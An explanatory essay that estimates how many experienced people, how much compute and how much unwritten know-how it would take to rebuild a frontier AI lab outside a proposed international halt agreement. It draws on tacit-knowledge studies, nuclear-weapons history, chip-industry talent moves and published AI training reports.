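# How many people and how much unwritten know-how it takes to rebuild a frontier AI lab abroad

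## What would have to be rebuilt, and why does it matter?

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in 2026, with several Chinese companies some months behind. Some researchers want an international agreement between governments to halt this work or confine it to a joint project under shared supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such an agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, caps the size of training runs and bans research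 that would bring such AI closer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet.

If an agreement of this kind came into force, some researchers or companies might try to continue their work in a country outside it. How much that would matter depends on how hard it is to rebuild a frontier lab. Inspectors can count chips and governments can follow money, but it is much less clear how much a lab's ability depends on tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge people use in their work but have not written down or cannot fully write down.

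### What a frontier lab consists of

A lab produces trained models. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Developers train the network by running examples through it and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and some developers publish theirs as open weights for anyone to download. Having a copy isn't enough to know how to make a better model, so someone who downloads or steals a model still lacks much of what a lab has.

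Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images and other general data to give it a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape the model's skills and behaviour by training it on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for a good result. They alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want.

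The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour. It also finds that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when people use a model, and less from model size alone. This does not show that post-training needs more experts, or that experienced staff have become more valuable to a newcomer, because some of the labour is data labelling, which a newcomer can hire people to do.

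Compute is the computing power a lab uses to train, test and run its models. People measure it in chips or in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Labs rarely publish such figures, so larger runs may well exist. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth as much.

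Estimating how many chips a training run used from its operation count requires the chip's speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that Nvidia's H800 chip can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second and that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of that. At 25 percent, DeepSeek-R1 would have kept about 2,000 H800s busy for three months, and Grok 4 about 260,000. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true numbers are probably higher.

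These figures cover only the final run, which produces the released model. A lab also spends compute on trial runs at various scales, on generating training data and on models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3 and 22.6 percent. An outsider who knows only the size of the final run will therefore badly underestimate what the lab spent. A follower who already knows what works might skip much of the experimenting. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and a comparison of three companies with wide error bars cannot settle much.

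Leading labs use far more chips than any single training run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs it covers, about 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They depend mostly on rental contracts with cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

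Most of the money goes to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its personnel expenses for the whole first half of the year were about $3.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's share filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the same filing to put the company's commitments to future compute at roughly $800 billion. Reproducing one model would not require sums this large, since much of the spending serves customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

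The remaining parts are harder to price. They include the training data, which staff collect, filter and de-duplicate, and the software that engineers write to keep thousands of chips working together on one run. They also include the lab's working routines, above all for deciding which ideas deserve a large run. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in *Turning compute into intelligence*, published by the investor-run Air Street Press, described weighing each experiment's costs and benefits and passing useful results up to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. The core team, meaning the people who make the main training decisions, is much smaller than the total staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, many of them in sales, support or administration.

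### Three ways to carry on elsewhere

If a whole company moved, it could in principle keep its code, data, weights, routines and a staff who already work together, but it would probably have to leave much of this behind. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that a company trying to escape the American government's reach would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and that the government could block most of this under existing law. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would need millions. Moving the weights in secret would also be risky, because a highly capable model that appeared abroad without a long training run would immediately attract suspicion.

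A group of staff could instead resign, emigrate and found a breakaway lab. They would bring their experience, including their memory of what their old employer had tried and abandoned, and some trust in one another. They would lack the old employer's code, data and weights, and would have to find money and chips. Replying to a comment on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the writer agreed that American staff can probably move abroad, but maintained that without those resources they could not keep a company's lead. The essay itself says that what individuals remember is probably not enough to compete with the companies still in the United States. It offers no evidence for this, and the comparison is with rivals working at full speed. If the agreement had halted those rivals, a breakaway lab would face much less competition.

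In the remaining route, a government outside the agreement, or a company it backs, builds a lab at home and recruits a few experienced people from abroad. The host starts with money, electricity, perhaps a stock of chips, and local engineers who have never trained a frontier model. It can also start with another developer's weights. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Building on Qwen lets a country skip pre-training, so these projects are weak evidence that either country could pre-train a frontier model itself. Lawfare also reports that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born. Many of them have family or old colleagues in another country, but they might not be willing to leave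 for a lab that most of the world had outlawed.

### Why a few people might matter

MIRI argues that even a small number of emigrants could be a serious concern, a problem it calls talent flight. It reasons that few people can advance frontier AI, so if even some of them move to a country outside the agreement, they would help programmes there out of proportion to their number, because they bring expertise that the host cannot easily get otherwise. Member states would also lose experts and might then lose confidence in the agreement. Since members could also move forbidden research to non-member countries, each emigrant could make members more suspicious of one another. MIRI therefore wants the treaty's research bans to follow people across borders.

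Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the papers or announcements for six models and got 2,708, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies together had about 5,000 technical staff. They put the group critical to frontier development in the hundreds, citing David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". The estimate of 5,000 is rough and probably out of date, since the labs have grown quickly. Luan's number is one executive's opinion of whom he would put in charge of a very expensive project. We can't infer from it how many such people one lab needs, or how long a capable engineer without their track record would take to become one of them.

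The argument depends mostly on the word "disproportionate", which holds only if expertise is what the outside programme lacks. MIRI says that many of the dangers from non-members disappear if they have no chips. In its account, talent flight still matters because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a small team of very good researchers might, given time, work around a shortage of hardware. MIRI expects that to take a compute-poor state many years. The argument therefore depends on whether know-how or compute is the tighter limit, and on how much time the outside lab has.

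### A target that stands still and a target that moves

How much time an outside lab has depends on the agreement. If the agreement halts development, the best model in the member countries stops improving, and the lab can approach it slowly. If the members continue development in a joint project, the best model keeps improving. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and mention a globally monitored project as one of the conditions for ending it. Others have proposed a joint project instead of a halt.

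Reaching the frontier can therefore mean different things, and the easiest is matching an old model. This often takes no training, because an open-weight model of similar ability can be downloaded. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on a broad index of capabilities, counting from January 2026. The lag in hacking skills was longer, at six to seven months in October.

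Matching the best current model is harder, because better models keep appearing while the follower works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that even a lab that understood a rival's new methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the rival kept working. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. If a joint project kept that pace, an outside lab with a fixed stock of chips would fall behind by a further factor of five in compute every year, before counting any improvements in method that the project kept secret. A cautious project might go much more slowly, which would make it easier to catch up with.

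A lab can catch up by copying published methods or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But to pull ahead, it has to do something nobody has done before, either by developing better methods or by training at a larger scale.

During a halt, the compute needed to match the best existing model would keep shrinking. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations on the day of the halt would take 10²⁴ a little under six years later. That is the largest run their draft agreement permits anyone, and it would need about 500 chips for three months instead of about 260,000. However, the historical rate comes from a worldwide research community that publishes and competes freely, and the agreement would ban most of that work.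 A few outside groups would surely progress more slowly.

If governments halted frontier development in time, an outside lab that matched the frontier need not be a disaster in itself, because models at that level would already exist and the member states would have judged them tolerable. MIRI is concerned about the lab going further, though it would then have no stronger rival to copy and its researchers would have to make each advance themselves. But if the halt came so late that the last permitted models could already do much of the work of AI research, an outside lab that merely matched them would have the means to go further.

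Judging any of the three routes means estimating how many people, how much time and how much compute an outside lab would need. The people must have done particular kinds of work before at large scale. The time is the months or years it takes to match an old model, then the best current one, and perhaps to go beyond it. The compute includes chips for experiments as well as for the final run. A lab can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Experienced people save compute because they know which experiments to skip, and a lab with more chips or more years can run those experiments instead.

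## What is tacit knowledge, and how has it crossed borders before?

Some of what experienced people bring to a new lab is tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal on intelligence, explains that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared that governments would take control of science, as he believed Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had done. He argued that the knowledge behind research is too personal for any state to possess, so scientists should govern science themselves. If Polanyi was right, a government cannot get a frontier lab with money and documents alone.

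The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi use riding a bicycle as an example of tacit knowledge in a chapter of MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines*. Most people can ride, but nobody can put into words how, and parents teach children by showing them and letting them fall off. Codified knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call explicit, consists of words or symbols that people can store, copy and send to a stranger. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, points out that readers usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions. The same document can therefore be enough for one engineer and useless to another.

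What counts as tacit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built the procedure into machines, and a laboratory now needs only someone trained to use one.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied physicists at work since the 1970s, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He calls them relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume everyone already knows it, or haven't noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill that depends on a person's own body and brain, such as balancing on a bicycle. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balance,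 but nobody learns to ride by reading them. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. For example, how close a driver may cut in front of another car differs from city to city, and drivers learn it by living among people who share the convention. According to Taber's (2013) review of the book, Collins describes individuals as parasites that feed on knowledge located in society.

Someone who leaves a laboratory takes their bodily skill with them and can teach it by demonstration. They can also tell people their untold knowledge, if they realise that it matters. However, this covers only the part of the work they did themselves. They keep the habits they absorbed from the group but lose touch with the people who keep those habits current, and one person cannot re-create the group. A team that leaves together carries more of this community knowledge.

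It isn't clear how much of a laboratory's know-how belongs to the community in this sense. Taber's summary includes in this category the craft knowledge that sometimes moves between laboratories only when staff do. Yet much of what Collins found in his own fieldwork seems to be knowledge that nobody had noticed or got round to putting into words.

### A laser that nobody built from the papers alone

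In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to: five university departments, a defence laboratory and another government laboratory. He interviewed staff at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

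British scientists learned from published accounts that the laser was possible and who had made it, but not enough to make one themselves. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

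All the laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. In four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, somebody had moved for a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. Often a group would come home from a visit, build a laser that didn't work, and go back or telephone again.

Contact helped even though the people giving advice did not fully understand their own lasers. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins describes a detail that people working from articles got wrong. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor connected to an electrode, and a reader naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode is then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) is too high and the laser won't work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen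 the capacitor on a frame close to the electrode and copied that, even without knowing the reason.

Contact could also have shown people which difficulties they could ignore. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of its electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise, and could not make them. Another British group had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the first laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it did not talk to the other British group.

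Two respondents said they had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed. For a lab that recruits abroad, this suggests that managers who only know about the work are much less useful than people who have done it.

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins says that a new experimental technique is an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. He does not claim that building the laser from published sources was impossible. By the time he wrote, one article gave scale drawings, instructions for making the tools and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American group that used it began by telephoning its authors. Two or three firms were also selling the laser ready-made. These groups lost months and wasted some money because they lacked tacit knowledge, and the gap shrank within a few years.

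Western physicists could not match a Moscow group's measurements on sapphire crystals, partly because the Russians' technique for hanging the crystal from a greased silk thread was too subtle to describe. They succeeded only after a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and one of the Moscow scientists visited Glasgow.

### The case for uninventing the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since some governments have guarded the knowledge and others have spent enormous sums to get it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and making these weapons depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability, which they call uninventing the bomb. Tacit knowledge dies out if nobody practises and teaches it, whereas codified knowledge is almost impossible to lose once many people have copies. After a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, engineers could not build a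 new weapon just by following the surviving diagrams, documents and old weapons, and would have to reinvent much of what was lost.

The first evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists understood the main idea well, and Eugene Wigner told a colleague not to bother joining because the design would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had taken for granted, such as shaping unfamiliar metals and making explosives more precisely than any earlier use had required.

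MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers relied on simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but the interviewees said that the programs were approximations and that designers had to judge which parts of the output to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers, and another estimated about seventy. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook containing everything designers knew, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

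According to the interviewees, this judgement could deteriorate within a few years. During the three-year voluntary pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958, some senior staff left and the others came to trust their simulations more. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

Many of these witnesses opposed a permanent test ban, so they had an interest in saying that judgement needs testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who had most reason to defend written programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. They also concede that their interviewees mostly worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and that simple weapons allow more error.

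They give three other reasons why losing tacit knowledge would only partly uninvent nuclear weapons. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which makes a new programme much easier to justify and to focus. Engineers can pick up related skills in civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work. And somebody might find a cruder way to build a weapon than any government has used. Even partial uninvention would also require governments to stop wanting the weapons and nuclear materials to be controlled. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops this idea, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

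MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to examine whether money can make up for a lack of tacit knowledge. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a relatively large scientific workforce, ample computers and a thorough collection of published research. It bought advanced equipment from companies in half a dozen countries. By 1991 Iraq still had no bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that the lack of skilled personnel was its "nuclear Achilles heel". But Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, and Iraq never made enough nuclear material, so a shortage of skill cannot be the whole explanation.

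### Three physicists and a library

A US experiment seems to contradict the uninvention argument. In May 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb using only public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates and no experience with weapons. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, after the next unknown country that might try to build a bomb. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three man-years over two and a half years.

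They produced a detailed design. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Frank later told Dobson that a bomb built to it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. None of the designers had learned anything from an experienced weapons maker. To keep it that way, the laboratory had them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they couldn't pick up hints from facial expressions.

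They did have advantages over Los Alamos, since they knew that a bomb could work and had twenty years of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The physicists also had help with experiments. In a real programme, someone has to build the apparatus for a measurement and get it to work, which causes newcomers a great deal of trouble. Here the physicists wrote out a request, and a committee that included senior weapons staff stood in for the experimenters and supplied an answer. But the rules also put them at a disadvantage. Frank notes that they could not explain and defend their ideas to a larger group of able colleagues, a kind of feedback he calls vital.

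The physicists' account shows how people who learn a field from its literature can misjudge how much work remains. After completing an early design, they believed they could finish with some further calculations in "a month or two". Those calculations led them to what they called a completely new level of understanding, and the final design took about another year. They wrote that they would have handed in the earlier version if they had known how long it would take. An experienced colleague could probably have told them in an afternoon what they were missing.

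The historian Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical about the result. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012), he doubts that three newcomers' design would deserve much confidence, though he calls this a hunch and allows that physicists with relevant experience might do better. He also points out that, beyond a paper design, somebody has to produce the nuclear material, cast the explosives, make parts of the right shape and assemble the bomb without being killed. According to the National Security Archive, the experiment's own cost estimates assumed about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, and several hundred staff to run them.

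The experiment therefore weakens one half of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, that design needs experience. Three able outsiders without that experience produced a plausible design, although nobody ever built or exploded it. The experiment provides little evidence about production, where the real programmes struggled.

### Who crossed, what they knew and how long it took

Several countries have reproduced another country's atomic bomb, and two chip companies have recruited engineers from a stronger rival. The first American bomb took about three years to build, from 1942 to 1945.

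| Case | People with direct experience who crossed | Other starting knowledge | Time to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | None | American official history; about 10,000 pages from spies, including a description of the design | 4 years (1945–1949) |
| British bomb | More than 20 who had worked at Los Alamos | A manual that they helped write from memory | 5 years (1947–1952) |
| French bomb | None from weapons design; some from producing nuclear material | Published physics | 5 years (1955–1960) |
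| Chinese bomb | None | Soviet training and equipment; a few documents on design | About 9 years (1955–1964) |
| Samsung's 14-nanometre chips | One senior TSMC researcher and some colleagues | A large chip business of its own | About 4 years (2011–2015) |
| SMIC's 14-nanometre chips | The same researcher and some colleagues | Older processes and a 14-nanometre project already under way | About 2 years (2017–2019) |

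The Soviet atomic bomb project shows how much a country can learn from documents. The United States published an official history of its own project, the Smyth Report, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on historians' work, Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the field. Spies supplied what it left out. Two of them independently passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, so Soviet leaders could be confident that the design was real. The essay concludes that espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union would have had one within a few years anyway.

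MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the Soviet team had a detailed diagram of the American atomic bomb and still took slightly longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people for his laboratory. An official questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his people had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The documents mainly helped them avoid dead ends, since they could concentrate on an approach they knew had worked. Most of the four years went into building a nuclear industry, so the total doesn't show how long the design took to learn.

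Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain could draw on its own scientists who had worked on the American bomb. More than twenty had been at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before American law ended cooperation in 1946. They could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they had not been involved in everything, and their knowledge of how to work with plutonium was sketchy. Knowing what the finished weapon should look like did not tell them how to make it. The first plans, in 1944, were for a research establishment with fewer than 400 staff for weapons and reactors together. By early 1952, more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon alone.

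Stalin gave his project everything it asked for, while Britain had less money for producing nuclear material and other parts of the British state refused to release skilled staff. Because of these differences, the two cases don't show that experienced people are worth less than stolen papers. They do show that twenty veterans could not make up for a weaker programme, and that twenty people from one organisation can still leave important gaps in know-how.

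China's nuclear weapons project probably shows how much harder the work is without experienced help. Its designers had no contact with anyone willing to share hands-on experience of building a weapon. The Chinese remembered their Soviet advisers as "mute monks" who read but would not speak. The project took about nine years and several hundred thousand people, though China was also much poorer than the other countries compared here. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

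The history of nuclear weapons counts against treating tacit knowledge as a barrier. The first nuclear tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, and three of the four that moved on from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had. By contrast, Livermore's first two tests in 1953 failed, although the laboratory had access to all of Los Alamos's documents. It had very few people with design experience, but it had also chosen to try something new instead of copying. The record better supports Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but will probably make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

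Chip-making is a closer comparison for an AI lab, because the people who moved went between companies, for money, while the companies they left kept improving. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the leading maker of advanced chips for other firms. Its competitors can buy much the same machines from the same suppliers, so a good deal of its advantage comes from knowing how to run hundreds of production steps with few defects. Chip companies name each generation of this process by a size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations.

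The Chinese company SMIC began in 2000 with a founder and many engineers from Taiwan's chip industry. TSMC sued in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC paid $175 million to settle, and settled a second dispute in 2009 after a California jury found against it. The recruits, and whatever documents they brought, gave SMIC a working business, but it remained years behind TSMC, which kept improving its own technology.

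Liang Mong-song's career suggests that the right person can matter a great deal. He was a senior research director at TSMC, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. By early 2015 Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, slightly ahead of TSMC's comparable process. TSMC sued him, and Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips two years later. In a resignation letter that became public in 2020, during a dispute with SMIC's board, Liang wrote that he had led some 2,000 engineers from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, and that this normally takes a company ten.

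Liang was not a neutral judge of his own importance. Samsung was already one of the largest chip-makers in the world, and SMIC had begun its 14-nanometre project before he came. Nobody knows how fast either would have progressed without him. In each case, a few people, or a few dozen, brought the experience and worked with hundreds or thousands of local engineers who were already competent in closely related work. Ide's economic model represents this by assuming that each expert passes their full skill to several novices who work beside them. Real apprentices surely learn less than that, but a recruit who teaches will be worth much more to a new lab than one who only does their own work.

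### How training software differs

An AI lab's main product is software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Someone who has built one bomb needs more nuclear material for the next, and a company that opens a second chip factory has to raise its yields again, but a lab has to train a model successfully only once. An exact copy of a model's weights also behaves like the original, whereas the weapons designers had to judge whether two bombs of the same design were really the same.

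Much of an AI lab's work is also already in code. The laser's short wire was missing from the articles because nobody had thought to mention it. In a training program, its equivalent would be a setting in a file, and anyone who copied the file would get the setting without needing to understand it. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it. Tacit knowledge is therefore less of an obstacle for a company that moves abroad with its code, or a government that steals the code. A breakaway lab whose founders leave the code behind benefits less. The founders would be closer to the British scientists writing their manual from memory, except that a great deal of training software is public. Even with the code, a newcomer who doesn't know why a setting has its value may not know when to change it.

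Trial and error is also much faster in AI than it was in bomb design. The bomb designers got most of their knowledge from a limited number of very expensive tests, which were hard to measure because the explosion destroyed the instruments. Someone who trains models can run a small experiment in hours, record almost everything that happens inside it, and run it again with one thing changed. A group with no experienced colleague can therefore find many answers itself, if it has the compute. Newcomers can also ask language models, although it is uncertain how much unwritten know-how these have learned.

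These differences should make know-how easier to rebuild in AI than in nuclear weapons, and harder to uninvent. If an agreement halted frontier training for decades, as Scher and colleagues propose, the people who had done it would retire and their judgement would be lost. But the code and papers would still exist, and a later group could run the old programs and learn from the results, which no one can do with a bomb diagram.

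The advantage shrinks as runs get larger. Something that works in a small experiment can fail at full scale, and a final run is too expensive to repeat many times. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together is also partly physical work, because hardware breaks, and is more like running a factory than copying a file.

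## What know-how goes into a frontier model beyond the published recipe?

Many developers publish a technical report with a new model, describing its design, the size of its training run and the main settings, but these reports leave a lot out. Some of the missing material is secret, such as the exact proportions of the training data mix, and a new lab could learn many of these secrets by hiring one well-informed person from an existing developer. Some of it is skill, such as seeing from a graph that a training run is going wrong. To get skills, the lab would need several experienced people, or time for its own staff to practise.

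The leading American companies disclose little about their training. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang said that outsiders knew less and less about these companies' methods and still did not know the size of GPT-4. The best records come from developers who publish openly, and most concern models smaller or older than today's frontier. Meta documented two large runs, OPT-175B in 2022 and Llama 3 in 2024. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is the training team's long account of SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion weights. Tunstall, a member of that team, complains in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper".

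### Choosing and cleaning the data

Meta's engineers described their data work at length in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They collected text from the web, removed duplicate pages, and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. When they read samples, this rule seemed to delete good text along with menus and cookie warnings, but they kept it because tests showed strong improvements. They also trained small models to score the quality of each document. The final data was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text, and it totaled about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta published these proportions but neither the data nor a list of its sources.

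Someone who has seen a company's training data mixture can describe it quickly, but the description may not help much with a different model. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face's team started with 25 percent code, as other researchers had recommended. The model did significantly worse on English tests, so they cut the share to 10 percent. They ran their main data tests in shorter runs on models with the full 3 billion weights, because tests on smaller models can point to the wrong mixture. In their earlier projects, automatic methods of choosing the proportions had done no better than careful trial and error.

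A newcomer could follow the same procedure, since most of SmolLM3's data came from public datasets and the team published its test results. The work takes compute and patience more than rare expertise, although Hugging Face considers it the part of training that most affects the result.

### Testing small before training large

No developer can afford to find the right size for a very large model by training several of them. Meta's team trained many small models instead, with between 40 million and 16 billion weights, on budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. For each budget they found the model that made the smallest prediction errors and noted how many tokens it had trained on. They then fitted the results to a formula:

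N = A × C^α

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" estimates the best number of training tokens, N, for a compute budget C as N = A·C^α, with A at 0.29 and α at 0.53. Meta extended this formula from test runs to its real budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 4,000 times the largest test. The estimated best model had 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens of training data, and Meta trained one with 405 billion weights.

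Putting the published constants into the formula gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens, and ordinary rounding doesn't explain the whole gap. A follower would have to rerun the small tests, which they should do anyway because the best size depends on the data.

The answer does not have to be exact. Meta found that small departures from the best size do a large model little harm, and Hugging Face draws the same conclusion about the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. One of the British laser groups lost months trying to make its electrodes more precise than necessary. A new AI lab could make the same kind of mistake, but it can learn from the published reports that size and learning rate don't need to be exact.

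Much of the architecture, the layout of the network, is public too. Developers usually start from a design that already works. Qwen's first models were based on Llama's architecture, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 was based on DeepSeek-V3's. Companies that keep their weights private also keep their architectures secret, but one conversation can reveal them. Wang recalled that a guest on his podcast had revealed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token.

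Published reports rarely cover failed experiments. Hugging Face's team tested two newer optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, on a model with 1 billion weights, and both beat the standard one. At 3 billion weights, training with them broke down more often, and the team went back to the standard optimiser without being sure of the cause. Each failure is easy to describe, but no one employee knows about all of them, and a result at one scale may not hold at a larger one.

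### Keeping the cluster running

During pre-training, thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that over two months of training OPT-175B on 992 chips, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and forced the team to take more than 100 machines out of service. Lockwood calculates in *OPT-175B* that the run was working only 52 to 59 percent of the time. The team published its logbook, which a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes as 114 pages on months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

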